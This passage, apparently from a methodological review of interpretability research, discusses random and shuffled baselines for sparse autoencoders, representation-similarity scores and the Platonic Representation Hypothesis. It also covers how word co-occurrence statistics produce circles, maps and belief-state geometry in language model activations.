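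Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar comparison for SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomized versions of each:

- all weights replaced by random numbers with the mean and variance of the trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings and unembedding left in place
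- the model as it was before its first training step

As a further control, they ran the trained model on noise by giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

They scored 100 dictionary directions per SAE automatically. A language model reads passages in which a direction is active and writes a description, such as "legal terms". It is then given other passages with some tokens marked, and uses the description to predict whether the direction is active at those tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomized versions was wider in the smallest models.

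The likely reason is that a direction active only on the word "file" is easy to describe and check, and it can exist in a random network. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's activity spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in randomized ones, where most directions responded to one or a few tokens. The SAEs had found different things in the two kinds of network, but the score did not reflect this.

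Defenders of SAEs made much the same point in a forum discussion of the result, noting that the AI company Anthropic had already run this control in 2023 on a one-layer model. With random weights, many directions responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The defense seems only partly right to methodologically minded readers. It counters the charge that SAEs find nothing, but a high automated score still isn't evidence that a direction reflects anything the network learned.

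### Partly random SAEs

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) keeps the trained network and randomizes the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each dictionary direction is, and a decoder, which contains the directions. The paper either fixes one of the two at random values and trains the other, or trains both but keeps each direction's cosine similarity to its random start at 0.8 or higher.

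On Gemma-2-2B, the best baselines scored close to the fully trained SAE on all four measures. They scored 0.87 against the SAE's 0.90 on automated interpretability and 0.79 against 0.85 on the share of variance explained. On sparse probing, which predicts a concept such as sentiment from the single best direction, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. On causal editing, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. Causal editing tests whether someone can change one fact in the model's answers without changing a related one, such as moving Paris to Japan while Parisians still speak French.

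These figures don't all come from the same baseline, however. The results for one type of SAE at layer 12 show the difference:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random, with matched covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

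The SAE whose directions stay near a random start also has a lot of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of only 0.02, so training can align a direction with a concept far more closely than chance would. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start has almost no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given concept direction, but a direction may not need to be that close to be useful.

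The fixed random directions are a cleaner test. They do much worse than the trained SAE on variance explained and causal editing, but nearly match it on sparse probing, probably because sparse probing uses the best of 73,728 directions, some of which will correlate with almost any concept. Across models, layers and types of SAE, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on sparse probing and causal editing.

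An experiment with artificial data gives clearer evidence against relying on variance explained. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some active much more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* supports that reading. The paper audits SAEBench, the standard set of tests, and concludes that two of the benchmark's measures are unfit for use and that others are noisier than researchers had assumed.

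### Sensitive directions in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated activations at an early layer of GPT-2 in various directions and measured how much the model's predictions changed. When they started from real activations, the predictions hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40°. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance had no such plateau.

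They also found that the plateau ended sooner when they moved an activation toward another real activation than toward a random vector with matched covariance. This fit a theory that networks suppress small random disturbances but respond to changes along the directions of concepts. Heimersheim and Mendel had already rejected uniformly random directions as a baseline because the model was much less sensitive to them.

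Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the matched baseline. Moving an activation x toward a target t gives

x + α(t − x) = (1 − α)x + αt.

At α = 0.5, half of the original activation is gone, so the experiment mixed the effect of adding something new with the effect of deleting what was there. Lee and Heimersheim instead added the difference between two activations unrelated to x. These directions had less effect on the predictions, and it made little difference whether the two activations were real or random with matched covariance. It isn't obvious why the deletion had favored real targets, since both of the original directions included it. Heimersheim added a note to the first report expressing less confidence in the result.

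The new baseline also changed a finding about SAEs. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction had seemed to disrupt GPT-2 far more than a random change of the same size. But at layer 6, the replacement was about as disruptive as covariance-matched differences, though the comparison varied between layers.

The plateaus themselves held up in a comparison with artificial activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations assembled from SAE directions lack plateaus, even when their statistics resemble those of real activations.

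Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, returned to the original question with a different measurement. Let A and B be the sizes at which changes along two directions, each on its own, end the plateau. If a mixed change with components a and b also ends it, they fit

(a/A)ᵖ + (b/B)ᵖ = 1.

If we rescale each direction by its own threshold, then with p = 2 only the overall size of the change matters. With a larger p, the model responds more to either direction alone than to a mixture of the two. The strictest baseline averages the differences within 30 random pairs of activations, so it has the covariance of real differences.

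In Gemma-2-9B, the exponent averaged 2.42 for concept directions computed from pairs of contrasting sentences, 2.28 for SAE directions, 2.05 for the strict baseline and 2.03 for uniformly random directions. The result for concept directions held in five other models. The effect is small, though. At p = 2.42, an even mixture has to be only about 6% larger than a change along one direction to have the same effect. The concept directions also came from sentences written for the purpose and the strict baseline from web text, so they differed in more than meaning. A high exponent also isn't enough to identify a concept. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* mentions early searches for directions with a high exponent, which found some that didn't otherwise behave like concepts.

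### Baselines that are too weak or too strict

A baseline is too weak if it removes more than the claimed structure. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) shuffles the order of the layers as one of its controls. Because the residual stream is a running total, any network's path from layer to layer would look smoother than a shuffled one. A model at initialization can be too weak a baseline as well, because training also changes the size of the weights. Heap and colleagues found that random weights with the same variances as the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than the initial weights did.

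A baseline is too strict if it retains part of the claimed structure. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compresses each activation to 64 random combinations of its coordinates and trains a probe on them. These combinations roughly preserve the distances between activations, so the probe may still do well. The paper rightly treats this as a test of compression and uses shuffled labels to estimate chance performance.

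How strict a baseline should be depends on the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* revisits the finding that a linear probe can read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. In the small model Pythia-160m, the token embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through randomized layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Shuffled labels are the right baseline for the claim that the model contains information about location, and the embeddings easily exceed it. Randomized layers are a better baseline for the claim that later layers add to this information. The final trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above them, but the gain in R² was modest. The difference in standard deviations was so large only because the random networks hardly differed from one another.

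A clearly stronger pattern in a trained network than in an untrained one shows only that training produced the pattern. It may come from which words occur together in the training data, and the network's later layers may never use it.

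## Check claims that two networks share a geometry

A pattern that training produces might still be specific to one network. That is unlikely if a second, separately trained network has the same pattern. If networks trained on different kinds of data share it, this suggests that the data have something in common. But two networks usually have different axes and often different numbers of coordinates, so we can't compare their activations entry by entry. Researchers instead give both networks the same n inputs, or matched ones such as pictures and their captions, and compare how the inputs' activations are arranged relative to one another in each network.

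### Three similarity scores

Let each row of a matrix X hold the first network's activation for one input, and let the same row of Y hold the second network's activation for that input. We subtract the average from every column. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the cosine similarity between the two tables of inner products, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, treated as long vectors. Rotating either network's activations or rescaling all of them by the same factor leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching a single axis doesn't.

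Representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes the distances between all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n inputs, ranks them within each network, and computes the correlation between the two rankings.

Neighbor overlap uses even less of the geometry. If N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the sets of input i's k nearest neighbors in the two networks, the score is

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

The toy network places the four seasons, after centering, at (3, 0), (0, 2), (−3, 0) and (0, −2). Suppose a second network places them at (2, 0), (0, 3), (−2, 0) and (0, −3). This is also a loop in calendar order, but it is longer along the second axis instead of the first. The last column below gives the average score over all ways of shuffling the second network's seasons.

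| Score | Value | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| RSA | 0.92 | 0 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 2 | 1 | 0.67 |

The two networks agree completely on which seasons are neighbors, but less closely on the distances between them. The perfect neighbor overlap is weak evidence of a shared geometry because shuffling the seasons still gives an overlap of 0.67.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

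*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim of this kind. It proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name alludes to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Here the shadows are pictures and texts, and the real objects are the world that produces both.

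Their mathematical argument concerns an idealized world of events, in which every event has exactly one picture and one text. It assumes contrastive training, in which a network learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. This training pushes the inner product of the activations for a and b toward

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

up to a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Because pictures and texts correspond one to one, these probabilities are the same for both, and so are the resulting inner products. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument strictly holds only under this correspondence. A real caption leaves out most of what is in the picture.

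Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. They computed neighbor overlap with k = 10 for every pair of layers and reported the highest value. Better language models had more overlap with vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this means strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment. They also reported that CKA showed only a very weak trend. They preferred neighbor overlap partly because it may not matter exactly how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

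### Wide networks look alike by chance

Suppose two networks have nothing in common, and all their activations are independent draws from a standard normal distribution with d coordinates. Each of the d² entries of XᵀY is a sum of n products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its square averages n. The numerator of CKA is therefore about nd². In XᵀX, the d diagonal entries are each about n, and the squares of the roughly d² other entries average n, so

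‖XᵀX‖² ≈ dn² + d²n = nd(n + d).

The same holds for Y, which gives

CKA ≈ nd² / [nd(n + d)] = d/(n + d).

With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 inputs, the chance level is 4,096/5,096, or about 0.80. With 512 coordinates and the same number of inputs, it is about 0.34, so larger models could appear to converge even if their activations were pure noise. Lowering the chance level to 0.05 with 4,096 coordinates would take about 78,000 inputs.

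Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give nearly the same formula and show the effect with real data. They compared image classifiers with brain recordings from people looking at pictures. Shuffling the brain responses, so that they no longer matched the pictures, lowered CKA only slightly for one type of recording and not at all for the other. A debiased version of CKA, which averages zero for unrelated data, was near zero for the shuffled responses. When the responses were correctly matched, it showed a small similarity for the first type of recording and none for the second. But *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds that a popular corrected estimator is still biased when researchers record only some of the neurons, as they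 must in a brain.

The uneven variance of real activations lowers the chance level. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all random pairings of the inputs:

√(r_X r_Y) / (n − 1).

Here r is the participation ratio, the square of the sum of the PCA variances divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 50 if the variance is spread evenly over 50 directions. For two such networks and 1,000 inputs, the chance level would be 0.05, however many coordinates the networks have.

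Neighbor overlap has a much lower chance level. If the networks are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbors in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k neighbors in the other. This is about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,000, and it doesn't depend on width. The score of 0.16 is about 16 times chance.

### Repeating the layer search

Depth adds a second bias when the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, because deeper models have more pairs. A language model with 32 layers and a vision model with 24 have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 independent chance scores would typically be about three standard deviations above their average. The real effect is smaller because neighboring layers resemble each other. Picking the highest score also favors layers with a high participation ratio, where the chance level of CKA is highest.

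Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both biases with a permutation test. To compare a vision model with a language model, they proceed as follows:

1. Compute the similarity score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each picture has a random caption. All layers of the language model get the same shuffle, which preserves the geometry within each layer and the resemblance between layers.
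3. Recompute the score for every pair of layers and again keep the highest, even if it comes from a different pair than before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 200.
5. Sort the real result together with the shuffled ones and take the score 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
6. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the real result, or zero if s is below τ.

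If s = 0.85 and τ = 0.81, the calibrated score is 0.04/0.19 = 0.21. Identical geometries still score 1. Step 3 applies the same search to the baseline as to the finding. In simulations with unrelated networks, Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave deeper networks higher scores.

They applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same Wikipedia data as the original study. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. Procrustes distance, another global measure, is the mismatch that remains after rotating one set of activations onto the other. Its correlation with ability fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85.

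The models therefore agreed increasingly on which inputs are neighbors, but they did not agree on how far apart the neighbors are. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues propose that networks converge to shared local neighborhoods, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since a shared global geometry would imply shared neighborhoods. A correlation of 0.45 is also still a trend, though a weaker one.

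### Neighbors, trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once, since neighbor overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances when comparing the two networks. This measure is the share of links that the two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links with the smallest total length that connects all n points.

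After the same calibration, this score was significant for all 204 pairs of models and generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that the networks' global structure converges too, provided the comparison ignores distances.

They then required distances to agree as well. They normalized distances within each network and gave each shared neighbor or link a weight of exp(−m/t), where m is the absolute difference between the logarithms of its two distances and t sets the tolerance. The scores fell to these shares of their original values:

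| Tolerance t | Neighbor overlap | Tree overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A single moderate mismatch can explain all of this large decline. If the differences m followed an exponential distribution with an average of 0.16, so that distances typically differed by about 16%, the weights would average 86%, 38% and 6%. The trend with model size also weakened as the tolerance shrank. This result is more informative because You et al. measured the trend with rank correlations, which don't change if all scores shrink by the same factor.

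The tree reflects global structure less than it seems to because, as Shi and colleagues point out, it always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbor. In their own comparison of vision and language models, these links made up about 88% of those that two trees shared. The number of remaining shared links was above chance in nearly all pairs of models but showed no clear trend with size. Comparing spanning trees therefore adds little evidence of global convergence beyond neighbor overlap with k = 1.

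### A partial defense of global convergence

Shi and colleagues also argue that the calibration may have removed the trend in CKA. Suppose the best-matching layers of two small models have a CKA of 0.30 and the threshold is 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.22. For two larger models, the best-matching layers reach 0.35, but another pair of layers has such a high participation ratio that the threshold rises to 0.30. The calibrated score falls to 0.07, although the best match has improved and its own chance level may not have changed. The method is still a valid test of whether the models are related at all, but its scores can be misleading about how closely they are related.

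The table gives the rank correlation between language-model size and the highest CKA with vision models in four model families.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as CKA, but in Pythia, CKA grew faster. When Shi and colleagues compared only middle layers or only last layers, without a search, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence "remains open", which seems right. Two of the families have only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend.

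Their results also expose a weakness in the evidence for neighborhoods. A few unusually large activation entries can reverse the trend with model size, for both neighbor overlap and CKA. The original study capped these entries before comparing activations. Without the cap, the correlation between model size and neighbor overlap in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models fell from 0.84 to −0.92, and the correlation between model size and CKA fell from 0.70 to −1.00.

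### How local the neighborhoods are

With 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbors are the closest 1% of the sample. If the sample contains only a few cars, each car's nearest neighbors will include the other cars in both networks. With millions of pictures, a car's nearest neighbors in a vision model may be cars photographed from the same angle, while its caption's nearest neighbors in a language model may be captions that mention the same make.

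Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the set of candidate neighbors from 1,024 to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model's 10 nearest neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger set doesn't make agreement impossible. When the number of neighbors compared was kept at 1% of the set, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the set grew.

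The neighborhoods that survived calibration are therefore coarse. Koepke and colleagues found the same division with RSA on a large set of labeled photographs. The correlation between vision and language was 0.75 when they used only the three strongest components of each model's activations, but it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Models of the same kind agreed on the weaker components, so those components weren't just noise. Longer captions improved the match only up to about 100 to 250 words. The trend may also be ending, since recent language models that do better on reasoning tests no longer align more closely with vision models.

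### What shared geometry says about meaning

Researchers disagree more about what the resemblance between networks means than about whether it exists. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but says there is no consensus on what the networks converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues for a shared semantic structure across text and images and considers it relevant to how symbols get their meaning, but rejects the Platonic interpretation as unclear.

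Geometry alone can't determine what the points stand for. The four compass directions could form exactly the same loop as the four seasons, and every score in this section would be 1 if we paired north with spring, east with summer and so on. In the experiments with pictures, the researchers supply the pairing by matching each picture with its caption. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on similar grounds that the Platonic hypothesis needs a criterion for what a representation is about, and that this requires looking at how the whole system uses the representation.

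A resemblance between networks calls for a common cause, but that cause need not be the structure of the world. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that networks trained on the same data could share its quirks, so convergence between vision and language models would be stronger evidence of a shared world structure. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original paper, considers both kinds of model "shadows of the same world". Alexei Efros, a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave*, replies that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design. People also chose what to photograph and how to describe it, so the models may share human categories.

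Similar architectures can also make two networks' activations similar, even before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. Shuffling the inputs wouldn't reveal this problem, because untrained networks that receive the same text do have related activations. Untrained networks are therefore a necessary second baseline when the two models have similar architectures and inputs.

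Even when training makes two networks' geometries similar, the similarity doesn't show that the networks compute in the same way. Networks with the same function can also have different geometries. *Convergence Without Understanding* finds that trained language models resemble each other mostly in the layers that process the input, before the models settle on an answer. The resemblance was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

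## Ask whether the training text alone explains the shape

Networks trained on similar text can end up with the same shape in their activations because the text already contains it. A network may have the shape without using it. Suppose a small network is trained to output the sum of two numbers, x and y, and in every training example the point (x, y) lies on a circle. If the hidden layer is an invertible linear map of the inputs, its activations lie on an ellipse, and PCA shows a clean loop. PCA didn't create the loop, since it also exists in the full activation space. But the network only adds, and it would add x and y just as well if (x, y) were off the circle.

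### Features of the data and features of the model

A feature of the data helps describe the activations, while a feature of the model is a pattern that the network's later computation depends on. In the example, the sum x + y is both, but the loop is only a feature of the data.

We can't tell from one layer's activations alone whether later layers use features separately or in combination. Suppose a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. An SAE can describe them with one direction per object, so that only one is active at a time, or with separate directions for the two colors and the two shapes, so that two are active at a time. SAE training favors the first description because it penalizes the number of active directions. Later layers might still read color and shape separately, or they might respond only to red squares, and the activations would be the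 same in either case.

Such a description can still be useful. A direction for red squares shows that the layer contains information about color and shape, which may be all someone monitoring the model needs to know. But to support a claim about how the network computes, we need evidence from outside the layer, such as the training text. If the text's statistics already predict a shape in the activations, finding it there gives us little reason to think that later layers depend on it.

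### From word counts to a circle of months

The theory that Karkada and colleagues developed starts from counts of word pairs. Let P(i, j) be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P(i) and P(j) their individual probabilities. Define

M(i, j) = 2 · [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / [P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)].

The entry of M for two words is 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they appear together three times as often as that. Methods such as word2vec approximately choose word vectors whose inner products match M as closely as the number of coordinates allows. The principal components of the word vectors are therefore approximately the eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

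Now assume that M depends only on how far apart two months are in the year. As with activations that change at a steady pace, the eigenvectors are then waves. For example, let M be 1 for a month with itself, 1/2 for neighboring months, 1/4 for months two apart, and so on down to 1/64 for months six apart. If c(s) is the value for a separation of s months, the eigenvalue of a wave with k cycles per year is

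λₖ = c(0) + 2[c(1) cos(30°k) + … + c(5) cos(150°k)] + c(6) cos(180°k).

For k = 1 this gives 1 + 2(0.433 + 0.125 + 0 − 0.031 − 0.027) − 0.016 = 1.98. The full list is:

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Number of components | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95 | 1 | Removed by centering |
| 1 | 1.98 | 2 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 2 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 2 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 2 | 8% |
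| 6 | 0.33 | 1 | 4% |

The first two components put month j at

√(2λ₁/12) · (cos 30°j, sin 30°j) = 0.575 · (cos 30°j, sin 30°j).

These are twelve equally spaced points on a circle, one for each month in calendar order. On the next two components, the twelve months go around a circle twice, so January and July coincide. All of this comes from a table of word counts, without a transformer.

Historical years form an open sequence, so they give a rippled curve instead of a loop. Places on a map give two-dimensional waves, and the leading components vary most slowly across the map.

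The theory also explains why a linear probe can read off a date or a latitude. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, so the probe can reconstruct the coordinate even though no single component contains it. Karkada and colleagues prove a bound on the probe's squared error. The bound shrinks roughly as 1/r for dates and 1/√r for maps, where r is the number of components the probe may use.

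### How well the prediction fits

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia. The values of M for months and for years fell roughly exponentially with distance in time. The predicted curves closely resembled those of word vectors trained on the same text and of activations in the language model Gemma 2 2B.

Some of the mismatches support the theory. "May" is out of place in the word vectors because it is also a verb, but it isn't out of place in Gemma when the prompt is "The month of the year is May". The two world wars put kinks in the curve of years because so many articles discuss them. Other mismatches come from how Gemma splits text into tokens. It splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. In Gemma's map of US states, the leading component separated states by the number of tokens in their names, and the researchers left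 that component out.

The comparison with Gemma is mostly visual, however, and other processes that make neighboring months similar would give much the same curves.

In a more demanding test, Karkada and colleagues removed the direct evidence about the months by setting M to 0 for every pair of months, as if months appeared together no more often than chance predicts. They then computed word vectors with 1,000 coordinates from the edited table. The vectors for the months, excluding "May", still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the deleted values.

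The missing information came from other words. "Ski" occurs near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Ten strongly seasonal words together with the twelve months were enough to recover the circle, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The edit changed only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, and the seasons influence many words, so the leading eigenvectors hardly changed. Compression also matters, because vectors with as many coordinates as there are words could reproduce the zeros. So deleting every sentence with two months from a model's training text would not rule out word counts as the source of its circle.

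### A ring planted in the text

Showing that text statistics produce a shape in a transformer requires changing the text and training again. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, did this with an eight-state hidden variable. Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with 95% probability and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbors on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on these documents, and a control model on text written with the same eight directions, but where the active direction could change to any of the other seven.

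When Jerpelea averaged the first model's activations for each state, the eight averages formed a ring in the right order. But the ring could arise because activations just after a switch still reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbor, making the averages of neighboring states more similar. Jerpelea repeated the analysis using only the part of each document before the first switch, and the ring disappeared from the first two principal components.

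The ring was still present in other directions. A plane fitted to the ring order contained 38% of the variance between the averages. The mean share over all possible orders is exactly 2/7, or 29%, so the ring is a modest part of the arrangement. But the true order gave a higher share than any of the other 2,519, while in the control model it ranked near the middle. The two models' training texts differed in which states followed one another, so this is good evidence that the sequence of states shaped the geometry, although Jerpelea trained only one model on each text.

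### Maps of space and time

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reports the best-known maps inside language models. Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures and trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of each name. On held-out names, R² was 0.88–0.91 for coordinates and 0.79–0.84 for the year of death. Larger models did better, and nonlinear probes added little. They took this as evidence that the models learn coherent representations of the world and not just a large collection of superficial statistics.

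Gurnee and Tegmark also considered that the activations might contain only the country of each place. The probe could then learn the countries' coordinates from the labels and put every place at the center of its country. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Leaving the country out raised this error from 0.07 to 0.16 for the largest model, while guessing gives 0.5. The probes tended to put places in the missing country in the right direction but not at the right location. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a real map, since the model might also have features for regions larger than countries.

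The theory of word counts predicts that much simpler vectors should contain such maps. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this on the same names. One set of vectors averaged the GloVe vectors of the words in a name. Another came from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article a fixed vector based on the words around links to it and on the articles it is linked with. These are the results for the names that all the methods cover:

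| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error | R² for year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

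The article vectors achieve roughly the same R² as Pythia on coordinates and Llama on years. They have the advantage of each being tied to the right place or person, and they come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. But no network processed the names in context. Barenholtz also looked for words whose GloVe vectors are similar to those of eastern or western place names. Eastern names were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western ones to words tied to American cities and universities. Together, these words contain a lot of information about longitude, even though none of them specifies it directly.

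R² is a poor measure of a map because a predictor given only a place's country, which outputs that country's average coordinates, reaches 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than Llama. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama and 0.06 for GloVe. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every method did worse than predicting the average coordinates of the held-out places.

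Although the R² values are equal, Pythia's median error on places is less than half that of the article vectors, and Llama's is less than a third. Word associations are enough to explain why the activations contain a map. Llama's greater precision remains to be explained, though Llama may simply have learned richer word associations. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack a model of the world.

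The same comparison applies to inner states. Researchers have trained probes on language models to recognize emotions in stories that never name them. But a story without the word "grief" can still contain the vocabulary that usually surrounds it. Averaged word vectors assigned similar stories to the right one of twelve emotions 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for a uniform guess.

### Belief states

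Counts of word pairs can't explain every shape that a network learns from text. Consider a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit, and an observer who doesn't know where in the pattern the text begins. The observer's belief state is the probability of each of the three positions:

| Digits seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
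| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

After a 1, the digit was either the fixed 1, with a weight of 1/3, or a random digit that happened to be 1, with a weight of 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/6. Rescaling the weights to sum to one gives the second row. In the first and last rows, 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, but the beliefs and the predictions for later digits differ. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty, and we can calculate all the points before training any network.

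Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this for a source with three hidden states, for which the calculated points form a fractal inside a triangle. They trained a small transformer on the source's output and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the belief states. The fractal appeared in the mapped activations, including those for the 80% of inputs left out of the fit, and became sharper during training. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the mapped points collapsed to the center of the triangle. The fit alone therefore didn't create the fractal, because a fit flexible enough to do that would have reproduced it even with shuffled beliefs.

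Another of their sources produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Any two bits in this sequence are uncorrelated, so the table M would contain only zeros and word vectors would have no structure. The transformer still represented the 36 possible belief states. Distances between these representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, and distances between next-bit predictions with an R² of only 0.31. Shai and colleagues had fitted the representations to the beliefs, which favors the higher number. But activations that contained only the next-bit prediction could not have separated beliefs that share a prediction.

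Shai and colleagues found this geometry only when they combined the activations of all layers, and the final layer alone did not represent it well. The task also doesn't require this shape. They mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts this source perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They did not test whether their trained networks update beliefs by Bayes' rule or use the geometry to do so.

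### Belief states in language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for the same geometry in six openly available language models not trained on such sources. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters, such as F, Q and V, generated by one of 40 sources with hidden states. They designed 30 of the sources for the study, so the models are unlikely to have seen output from those 30 before. Linear probes trained on 1,000 late positions in each sequence predicted the beliefs at 4,000 others with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and the source. With shuffled beliefs, R² was near zero.

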